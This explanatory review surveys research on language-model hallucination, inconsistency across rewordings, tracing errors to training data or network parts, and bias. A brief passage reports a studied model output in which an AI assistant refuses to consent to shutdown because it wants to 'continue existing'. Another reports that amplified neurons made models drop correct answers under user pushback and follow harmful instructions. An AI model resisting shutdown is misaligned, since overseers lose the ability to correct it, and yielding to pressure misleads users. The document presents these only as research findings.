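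On average, models gave two or more different answers to 15–30% of questions when the wording changed, depending on the test, and three or four different answers to about 2–6%. Most models also did worse on the reworded questions. On MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than their usual range on the reworded ones. The ranking of the models barely changed.

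Among models with more than 15 billion weights, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models, the correlation was −0.51, so the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent. The published scores suggest that some weak models were consistent because they always chose the same option number, whatever the question. Several of the weakest, including two versions of Bloom, had exactly the same accuracy as each other on all six tests, between 22% and 27%, which is what would happen if they all did this. This is a simpler explanation than the one Lunardi and colleagues suggest, that weak models repeat an answer because they do not understand the question.

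The study's main weakness is that Lunardi and colleagues did not have people check that the new versions kept the original meaning. Their evidence is that models gave more varied answers as the researchers added versions, but versions that accidentally changed the question would also make the answers more varied.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, took more care over this. They discarded rewordings that were too close to the original, and used two automatic checks to remove those whose meaning had shifted. When people reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs, they judged 92–98% of them equivalent, depending on the test. The 13 models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest of them, were:

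| Test | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

Across all 13 models, rewording the questions usually changed accuracy by no more than 5 points, but up to 47% of questions got conflicting results. For example, Qwen 3 1.7B had the same accuracy on TruthfulQA for the original wording and for the majority result over all wordings, but the two results differed on 23% of the questions.

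On the factual tests, a result could be correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some conflicts are between a wrong answer and an abstention. Nearly all the conflicts for Qwen 3 1.7B on SimpleQA must be of this kind, because 47% of questions had conflicting results but the model was right only about 1% of the time. Two different wrong birthdays would both count as incorrect, so the measure doesn't capture the kind of inconsistency that Joan Tremlett's case illustrates.

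Faghih and colleagues also set the models to always take the most likely token, to rule out random variation. This doesn't rule out the effects of server load on models that run on a company's servers. Repeating each original question unchanged would have shown how much of the variation came from wording.

Larger models were more consistent. In the Qwen 3 family, the share of GSM8K questions with conflicting results fell from 48% for the smallest model (0.6 billion weights) to 16% for the largest (32 billion). Letting the models reason before answering also improved accuracy and consistency. Lunardi and colleagues had found that consistency fell by about 7% when their models reasoned. They took a majority vote over five sampled lines of reasoning for each question, mostly with older models, some of which could not follow the procedure reliably.

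In some cases, a model got up to 30% more questions right when a correct answer to any one wording of a question was enough. Faghih and colleagues interpret this as stored knowledge that the model fails to retrieve. That agrees with the evidence that models misstate facts they have learned, but the measure also counts lucky guesses. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right on each of six independent attempts will succeed at least once 47% of the time.

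To test whether models could access the extra knowledge, the researchers had them reword SimpleQA questions before answering. Six of seven models gave more correct answers, but most of them also abstained much less. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1's result is better evidence of stored knowledge, because its accuracy rose by 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong answers.

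### How much comes from the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the way researchers score answers. Many tests compare the probabilities of the option labels or search the response for an exact string. These methods can mark a correct answer wrong if a prompt leads the model to phrase it differently. With this kind of scoring, changing the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four models on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science.

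Hua and colleagues gave seven models six tests, each with 12 differently worded templates, and scored the answers twice. One score came from the conventional method, and the other from a language model that judged whether each response meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judge's scores, but twelve values with so small a deviation can't be more than about 0.025 apart.)

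The ranking of models also became steadier. For the four openly available models, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

This is a serious objection to studies that report large swings in accuracy. It also applies to the ambiguity figures of Ganesh and colleagues and the paraphrase study by Lunardi and colleagues, because neither study let the models answer in their own words. The figures for these models could be lower in conversation.

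But steady accuracy does not mean steady answers, and Hua and colleagues' own data show this. As a check on the judge, people graded the responses to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates:

| Test | Questions graded the same under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

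Hua and colleagues cite the 73% as evidence that templates have minimal impact. For the other 27% of questions, human graders marked a model right under some templates and wrong under others. The share of questions with changing answers may be higher, since different wrong answers get the same grade.

The results of this check only partly match those of Faghih and colleagues. For GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, Hua and colleagues' graders saw conflicts on 12% of questions, and Faghih and colleagues saw them on 18%, with abstention counted as a separate result. For the same model on mathematics, Hua and colleagues' figure was 32% and Faghih and colleagues' was 8%. The two studies used different problems, and Hua and colleagues graded only 50, so the size of the effect is still uncertain. Both studies support the finding that average accuracy is much steadier than the answers to individual questions.

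### Chatbots over ten weeks

The chatbots people use have web search, changing system prompts and frequent updates, which controlled experiments leave out. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks leading chatbots the same questions every day. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, it counts a chatbot as consistent if the chatbot gives "materially the same answer" over time and to different wordings.

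Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results, which cover ten weeks in 2026. Fact checkers assessed chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, some simple and some about contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. The checkers found clear inconsistencies in only a few cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

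This rate is much lower than in the experiments, but the two are hard to compare. Full Fact checks answers to a small number of widely discussed questions for differences that matter to a reader, whereas the experiments include thousands of obscure questions. When a chatbot's answer changes overnight, the cause could be random sampling, server load, an update to the model or its prompt, or a search that returned different pages.

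A consistency test would have missed other errors described in the report, because a chatbot can make them the same way every day. Several chatbots presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some gave outdated information as current.

### The reversal curse

Questions can also depend on the same fact without being rewordings of each other. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could usually name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as the mother of the actor Tom Cruise, but often could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Across such questions, it was right 79% of the time when asked for the parent and 33% when asked for the child.

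Next-token prediction explains how this can happen. The sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains the model to predict her name after his, but not his name after hers. The two directions are different contexts with separate terms in the loss, just like two wordings of a question, so the model gets no direct training on the second direction unless some text states the fact in that order.

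Tom Cruise's fame could be another explanation, since many pages mention him and few mention his mother. To test this, Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as a fictional person having composed a fictional piece of music. The models learned to complete the sentences in the order they had seen. When the order was reversed, they gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Models could easily reverse a sentence when it was in the prompt instead of the training text, so they were capable of the necessary logic.

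Leading models have improved since then, but the asymmetry remains. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that failures to recall stored facts were disproportionately common on reversed questions and little-known facts. Reasoning helps here too, because a model can list celebrities who might fit and then recall each one's mother, using the direction it learned.

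## Tracing an error to training data or to parts of the network

When an error comes from a model's weights, people may want to find its cause in the data, meaning the training texts that made the wrong answer probable, or its mechanism, meaning the parts of the network that produce the answer when the model runs.

Researchers have to find the training data behind an error separately from the parts of the network that produce it. A model may repeat a myth because a few hundred web pages state it, while units all over the network help produce the sentence. Finding the pages to delete doesn't show which weights to change, or vice versa. Researchers can now test whether a mistake can be traced to a particular part of the training data, which some people think is impossible.

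### Estimating the effect of one training text

The most direct test would be to delete a text, train the model again and see how the probability of the wrong answer changes. Nobody can afford to do this for each of billions of texts. Influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics that Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result from the trained model alone. If f is the logarithm of the answer's probability, deleting one of N training texts changes it by about

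(1/N) × ∇f · H⁻¹∇L

Here ∇L lists how the deleted text's loss changes as each weight increases, and ∇f does the same for f. H describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying by the inverse of H accounts for how much the loss on the other texts rises when the weights move from their trained values.

The ten sentences about professors, seven continuing with "he" and three with "she", make a small example. The model has a single weight q, the probability of "he", and its best value is 0.7. Deleting one "she" sentence has the following effect:

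1. The sentence's loss is −ln(1 − q), which has a slope of 1/0.3, or 3.33, at q = 0.7.
2. The curvature of the average loss is 0.7/q² + 0.3/(1 − q)², or 4.76.
3. The weight q therefore rises by about (1/10) × 3.33/4.76, or 0.07, to 0.77.
4. The slope of ln q is 1/0.7, or 1.43, so the log-probability of "he" rises by 1.43 × 0.07, or 0.10.

Retraining on the other nine sentences would give 7/9, or 0.778, so the estimate is close.

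For a large model, H is far too big to compute because it has a row and a column for every weight. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation that handles each layer of the network separately. This let them study models with up to 52 billion weights, up from a previous record of 300 million.

They found that many texts contribute to each output. Adding a copy of a text with an influence of 1 to the training set would multiply an output's probability by about 2.7. For the eight outputs they plotted, no text reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one in ten would take about 115 texts with an influence of 0.1, if their effects add up. The contributions were very unequal. In a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12–52% of the total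 positive influence, depending on the output.

The kind of training text that most influenced an output changed with the size of the model. In one output, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down because it wanted to "continue existing". For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts only shared words with this answer, and one was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For the largest model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

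Influence also fell to almost zero when the key phrases in a text came in the opposite order. This agrees with the experiments on the reversal curse.

### How far to trust the estimates

The formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights, but developers of large models stop earlier, and many sets of weights may fit the text equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore describe their estimates more narrowly, as estimates of how the model would change if it learned a little more from one text while its weights and other predictions stayed close to their current values. This may differ from the result of retraining without the text. They also searched only part of the training data and studied models before post-training.

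Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, that the method performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating H, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several more studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting examples.

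*Under the Influence* (2026) tests influence functions on pretraining data and reports somewhat more favourable results. The texts the method picks out are relevant on average, but they don't always have the property being studied. For example, a search for the source of Joan Tremlett's invented birthday might return pages about surveying that mention no birthdays.

Repetition in the training data also makes errors harder to trace. Data attribution methods estimate which training examples contributed to an output, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant texts and distractors lower their performance. If 500 pages state the same myth, deleting any one of them has almost no effect because the other 499 remain, although deleting all 500 might remove the myth from the model.

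This also affects evaluation, because researchers test these methods in two ways. One test checks whether the scores predict how models behave when retrained on random parts of the data. The other checks whether the method ranks documents known to support a fact above the rest. A method that gives each of the 500 pages a near-zero score could pass the first test and fail the second.

### Searching the training text

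A simpler approach is to search the training text for the model's words. OLMoTrace does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes all their training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report that it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds for an average response of 458 tokens.

The tool is fast because its developers sorted the whole collection in advance, so it can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest passages in each response that match the training text word for word, then keeps the ones that are long or contain unusual words. For each passage, it shows up to ten documents, ranked by relevance to the conversation.

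Ai2 used OLMoTrace to investigate why an OLMo model with 13 billion weights gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, when its pretraining data ended in December 2022. Ai2 found post-training examples from which the model had probably learned the later date, and removed content of this kind. Jiacheng Liu, the tool's lead researcher, told GeekWire that some other false claims come from documents that "just contain wrong things".

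Liu and colleagues warn that matching words do not prove a cause. A model might have produced the same sentence without the matching document, or learned a falsehood from texts that phrase it differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows the problem with rewording by renaming the variables in code snippets. OLMoTrace still did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but it fell far behind a competing method on snippets longer than 15 tokens because every new name interrupted the match.

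Developers can also trace a change in behaviour to post-training examples. According to Ai2, the company Goodfire used OLMo's open data to trace a decline in safety to individual preference examples, then tested targeted changes meant to reverse it. Similarly, OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward for creature words.

Some errors can therefore be traced to parts of the data. The clearest successes involve post-training, which is easier to search because it uses much less data. For the OLMo model with 32 billion weights, post-training used 1.6 billion tokens, about one in 2,900 of the total. Developers also know what they changed between one version and the next, which narrows the search.

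The claim fits other errors better. A mistake in reasoning may depend on thousands of texts that each contribute a little, but the model invented Joan Tremlett's birthday because no training text gave the real one. An influence function might show that millions of other people's birthdays taught the model to answer with a date, but deleting any of them wouldn't supply hers. It could instead estimate the effect of adding a sentence with the correct date, which is closer to the actual problem of missing information.

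### Tracing a hallucination to words in the prompt

The search can also start from the prompt. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) look for the words in a prompt that trigger a hallucination, then check whether the training text also links those words to the hallucinated answer. In one example, the model has to complete a name starting with "El" in a text about a successful singer who was born in New York and never watched *The Lion King*. Elvis Crespo would fit, but the mention of the film makes the model more likely to write Elton John, who composed songs for it and was not born in New York.

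They measure the strength of an association between some words s in the prompt and some words o in the output as

Ψ(o, s) = ln [P(o in the output | s in the prompt) / P(o in the output)]

The words in s need not be next to each other. If Elton John appeared in 1% of all outputs but in 8% of those whose prompt mentions *The Lion King*, Ψ would be ln 8, or about 2.1. If the associations act independently, their sum determines how probable the output is, so a strong wrong association can outweigh a weaker correct one. Hu and colleagues' key-task model has much the same structure, although they inferred its competing paths from models' answers rather than observing them inside a network.

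Sun and colleagues also derive why common associations dominate. In a simplified network, the amount that training changes an association is limited by the product of how often its words occur and the gap between the model's probability and the true one. Training therefore changes a rare association only slightly, even if the model is badly wrong about it.

To find a trigger, their program makes 512 variants of a prompt by replacing some of its tokens with similar ones. It then builds up the set of original tokens that is most strongly associated with the error. To test the result, the researchers kept only these tokens, up to half the prompt, and filled the rest with other text, some of it random. They recorded how often the same hallucination came back:

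| Model and task | Sun and colleagues' method | Best of the established methods |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, average of seven tasks | 46.5% | 19.8% |
| Llama 70B, biographies | 29.0% | 4.9% |
| OLMo 7B, average of seven tasks | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| OLMo 7B, biographies | 17.3% | 1.0% |

The comparison favours the new method because it searches for exactly what the test measures, while the older methods were designed to explain one output in one context. The averages also include a numerical task in which an established method reproduced 58.4% of Llama's errors, perhaps because few answers were plausible. The biography results are more informative because a particular wrong detail is unlikely to recur by chance.

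In one case, GPT-4o received the web address of a research paper and wrongly identified the paper as "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a famous paper from 2014. It made the same mistake when given parts of the address surrounded by gibberish.

For OLMo 7B, the researchers could also check the training text. They counted how often documents that contained a trigger also contained the hallucinated words, and found a correlation of 0.72 between this and how often the trigger reproduced the error. This is some of the most direct evidence that hallucinations follow associations in the data, but it does not establish that those associations cause the errors. Two phrases can occur in the same long document for unrelated reasons, and the researchers did not retrain the model without those documents.

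### Causal tracing and the best place to edit

Causal tracing looks for the mechanism instead of the data. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to find where a network stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. It takes three runs of the model:

1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and a program records the numbers that each layer of the network computes.
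2. The program adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less probable.
3. The program repeats the noisy run but restores the recorded numbers at one layer and one token, and measures how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.9 in the normal run and 0.1 in the noisy one. If restoring one layer brings it back to 0.6, that layer carries much of the information needed for the answer. Meng and colleagues found the largest effects in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. They concluded that these layers store facts, and developed a way to change a fact by editing the weights there.

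If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where tracing gives the strongest result. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that tracing gave no useful indication of which layer to edit to replace one fact with another. In one variant of the task, tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer alone predicted success far better.

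One reason may be that every layer adds its output to a running total that later layers use. An edit at one layer can override information from another, so it can correct the result without changing the source of the error. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made, and a strong tracing result doesn't show where to make the edit.

### A default refusal and how it fails

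In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, answers a question about a person. They worked with features, patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to recognizable ideas such as "a sport" or "an unfamiliar name".

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name. This refusal came from a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the refusal, and the model answers "Basketball".

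The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they switched on the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they weakened those features for Michael Jordan, its answers sometimes became uncertain.

The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the model lacks the answer. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. The familiar-name features were weakly active and blocked the refusal, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer. For a less well-known researcher, it declined without intervention.

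Joan Tremlett and the obscure titles in Fan and colleagues' test could be similar cases.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already reported related results for other models. Strengthening or weakening internal signals for known and unknown names could make a chat model invent facts about unknown people or refuse to answer questions about known ones. The signal for an unknown name also disrupted the part of the network that normally looks up a person's attributes.

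The account of Claude is incomplete. Switching on the "unfamiliar name" features alone did not make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers also chose examples where their method had worked, so the study does not show how many hallucinations come from this kind of failure.

### Hallucination-associated neurons

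In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons, the network's basic arithmetic units, whose activity accompanies hallucination. They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then measured how much each neuron contributed while the model was writing the answer itself, and trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using as few neurons as possible. The H-neurons are those that the classifier linked to wrong answers, and they make up fewer than one in 1,000 of the network's neurons.

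The table shows how often the classifier was right on new trivia questions and on questions about invented things, such as a nonexistent medicine. For comparison, it gives the results for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Trivia, random neurons | Trivia, H-neurons | Invented things, random neurons | Invented things, H-neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 91.1% |
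| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0% | 76.9% | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4% | 82.7% | 69.6% | 96.7% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, H-neurons did worse than random neurons on questions about invented things, although Gao and colleagues write that H-neurons did better in every model and setting. Half of the answers to the trivia questions were wrong, so a classifier that learned nothing would score about 50%. Classifiers using random neurons scored higher than this in all six models tested, so information about whether an answer is right seems to be spread widely through the network.

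The researchers then multiplied the H-neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, abandon a correct answer when a user disputed it, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, with hallucination as one result. The classifiers also worked on the corresponding base models, which suggests that the neurons acquire their role in pretraining. This is compatible with the theory that fitting text produces hallucination, but it doesn't test the rate of hallucination that the theory predicts.

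Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on two small Gemma models. They could detect hallucinations too, but could not attribute them to particular neurons. Of the 22 H-neurons they found in Gemma 3 4B across three sets of questions, 19 were closely correlated with neurons that the classifier had not chosen. Each time they resampled the training questions, the classifier chose a noticeably different group of neurons, and no neuron was chosen for all three sets.

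Switching off the nine neurons selected on trivia questions lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. This drop doesn't rule out that the neurons cause hallucinations, because the scoring counted refusals as wrong answers, and accuracy would fall if the model stopped making guesses that were sometimes right. The experiment shows that the neurons affect answers, but not that switching them off makes a model more truthful.

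Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether a classifier trained on one subject works on another. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, classifiers for five small models scored 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on others. Some of the tasks, such as judging the tone of financial news or finding security flaws in code, have little to do with invented facts, so the neurons may have tracked different kinds of mistake. Cavus and colleagues moved classifiers between three sets of factual questions and got better results, with scores between 0.626 and 0.868.

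### Bias and inconsistency

Tracing a bias to individual texts is harder than tracing a false statement, because a bias comes from many texts together. Deleting one "she" sentence out of ten raised the probability of "he" by about 0.07. With ten million sentences in the same proportions, deleting one would raise it by less than one ten-millionth. Researchers can still trace a bias to a large group of texts, as Thaler and colleagues did when they counted gendered words in OLMo's training data. Grosse and colleagues mention earlier work that used influence functions to diagnose bias in word embeddings, an older way of representing words as lists of numbers.

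In 2020 Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used a forerunner of causal tracing to study how GPT-2 produces gender bias. They changed a word such as "nurse" to one that states a gender, and measured how much of the resulting change in the pronoun's probability passed through each part of the network. Most of the effect passed through a small part of the network. This is evidence about how a model produces a stereotype, but it doesn't show whether the stereotype is stronger in the model than in the training text.

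The studies of H-neurons reveal little about inconsistency, because Gao and colleagues and Cavus and colleagues discarded questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Sun and colleagues' account fits inconsistency better. If the associations behind two answers are about equally strong, a small change in wording or a random draw can change which answer the model gives, as with the two birthdays at 55% and 45%.

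### Do these mechanisms contradict the distributional explanation?

The network computes the learned distribution through mechanisms in its weights, so tracing an error to one of them can't show that the error came from a source other than that distribution. Only evidence from outside the weights could show that, as it did with Anthropic's compiler bug.

That answer follows from the definitions, but it doesn't settle whether one small part of a network causes most hallucinations, or whether engineers could correct that part without harming other answers. If both were true, hallucination would resemble an ordinary bug, even though the fault would be in the weights.

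The evidence so far doesn't support this picture. The features that wrongly suppressed a refusal about Andrej Karpathy also let the model answer correctly about Michael Jordan, so removing them would also prevent correct answers. The H-neurons have many near-duplicates, and Gao and colleagues found that simply suppressing or amplifying them was not enough to control hallucination. Most of these experiments used fairly small models, though, and larger ones might be organized differently.

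The mechanisms explain something that the probabilities alone don't. The training text lacks both Joan Tremlett's birthday and Michael Batkin's sport, so a model has to guess or abstain in both cases. Whether it guesses may depend on how familiar the name seems, which a count of missing facts would not predict.

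## What each kind of repair changes

Suppose Joan Tremlett complains that the chatbot made up her birthday. The company running it could tell the model not to guess, connect it to a search engine, hide uncertain answers, retrain it or alter some of its weights. Each repair changes a different part of the process that turns a question into an answer, and that part largely determines which errors the repair can correct.

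| Repair | What it changes | What it leaves alone | Errors it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text before the answer | The weights | Guessing, openly stated bias |
| Retrieval and tools | The text before the answer, by adding outside facts | The weights | Hallucination about missing facts |
| Decoding rule or filter | The choice among possible answers | The learned distribution | Random variation, loss of variety |
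| Training data | The proportions that the weights fit | The training objective | Inherited bias, missing facts |
| Reward | The behaviour that training makes more probable | The text from pretraining | Guessing, inconsistency |
| Activation edit | Numbers inside the network while it runs | The weights | Bias about a known group |
| Weight edit | A small part of the weights | The other weights | One wrong fact |

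### Prompts

A prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, as the sentence about scoring did with GPT-5-mini. But it doesn't change the associations in the weights, and a different prompt can bring them out again.

Tests of bias show this. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 questions that invited a stereotype but didn't include enough information to answer. It correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. But when they gave it a list of 16 words and asked it to write "black" or "white" after each, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

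To score such a test, the researchers find the share of each of the two groups of words that the model pairs according to the stereotype, add the two shares and subtract 1. GPT-4's answer scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the maximum, and an even split scores 0. Across eight models, they found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. The models' decisions were biased too, though less strongly. For example, GPT-4 tended to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a white candidate for an executive's.

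Some scores may overstate social bias, because the word test forces a choice and words such as "dark" and "light" have associations unrelated to people. However, the pattern extends beyond race. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

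Training on human preferences can leave the same gap. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which had such training. They rated the adjectives each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When the prompt only quoted someone writing in African American English, the average was −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two models may differ in other ways, but the later one clearly still associated the dialect with negative adjectives.

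Instructions against bias can also fail when the rest of the prompt changes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen job applicants, using four different anti-bias instructions. With short, simple prompts, the models showed little bias. The researchers then added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, despite the anti-bias instructions. The differences favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, so an instruction to help historically disadvantaged groups would have widened them.

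A model's own reasoning also becomes part of the text before its answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning:

| Models | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
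| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The GPT row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. Claude's result is better evidence because only the setting changed. Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative tone of the word "cause". This suggests that it helps a model apply what post-training taught it about stereotypes, rather than weakening associations in general. A follow-up question can have a similar effect. According to *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own word pairs when asked that question. Users who don't ask it will still get the biased pairs.

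### Retrieval and tools

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds outside passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. If a passage gives Joan Tremlett's date of birth, the model only has to copy it. A calculator or a database can also add a result to the prompt.

This is the most direct repair for a missing fact. It also helps when a model has stored a fact but fails to use it, as with Hu and colleagues' questions about scientists. In Fan and colleagues' tests, some errors remained even with web search.

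How much retrieval helps depends largely on what the search finds. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer. The answer doesn't have to be correct, because a running system has no answer key to check it against, so a page with the wrong birthday counts as sufficient. The leading models of 2024 usually answered correctly when the text was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

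Retrieval made these models abstain less overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this change is desirable, since retrieved text lets a model answer questions it otherwise couldn't. But Joren and colleagues suggest that any text, even unhelpful text, may also make a model more likely to answer.

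Operators can counter this by telling the model to answer only from the retrieved text, but that also stops the model from using what it has learned. In an experiment in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model given this instruction and three true but off-topic passages abstained all 147 times, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. With ordinary search results, it was about six percentage points less accurate than without retrieval. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without retrieval and "Not enough information" with it. The runs without retrieval had to use a different instruction. The questions were also about well-known subjects, and retrieval would probably look better on obscure facts.

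False passages are harder to guard against. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights on the same questions with different retrieved texts. When the text lacked the answer and the prompt asked the models to abstain if unsure, they answered at most 3% of the questions. When the text included a fluent passage supporting a wrong answer, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3%. Of these answers, 63% repeated the false name in the passage and 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason first made little difference. Larger models may do better, but a model has no sure way to tell a false birthday on a web page from a true one.

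### Searches that depend on the wording

Retrieval can also introduce inconsistency. Ganesh and colleagues added Wikipedia search to their experiments on reworded prompts. More questions got consistently correct answers, but many errors that had been the same under every wording now varied with the wording. Rewording was most likely to retrieve a different document for the questions whose answers varied. The search matched words, so replacing "born" with "birthday" could change the results.

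Even when a search compares meanings, rewording a question can change which documents it returns. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), from Capital One and the University of Maryland, measures the overlap between the results for two wordings by dividing the number of documents they share by the number of different documents in both lists. If each search returns five documents and three are the same, the overlap is 3/7, or 43%. The average overlap for a search program that compares meanings was between 27% and 52% on six sets of questions.

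The same study separates the effect of the search from the effect of the model. On the trivia test TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B's consistency across wordings was 77.8% when each wording triggered its own search, and 88.5% when every wording was given the same documents. The search therefore accounted for about half of the inconsistency, and the model's sensitivity to wording accounted for the rest.

The size of the effect varies. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) compares a model's answers to original questions with its answers to versions reworded by people. For QwQ-32B, retrieval lowered the similarity score from 0.594 to 0.370 on one set of questions, but only from 0.684 to 0.646 on another. For a few kinds of automatic rewording, retrieval slightly raised the score.

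### Decoding

Setting the temperature to 0 and using code that is unaffected by server load makes a model repeat its answer to the same prompt, but the answer can still change when the prompt is reworded. For example, the consistency figures for Llama 3.1 8B come from runs that always took the most probable token.

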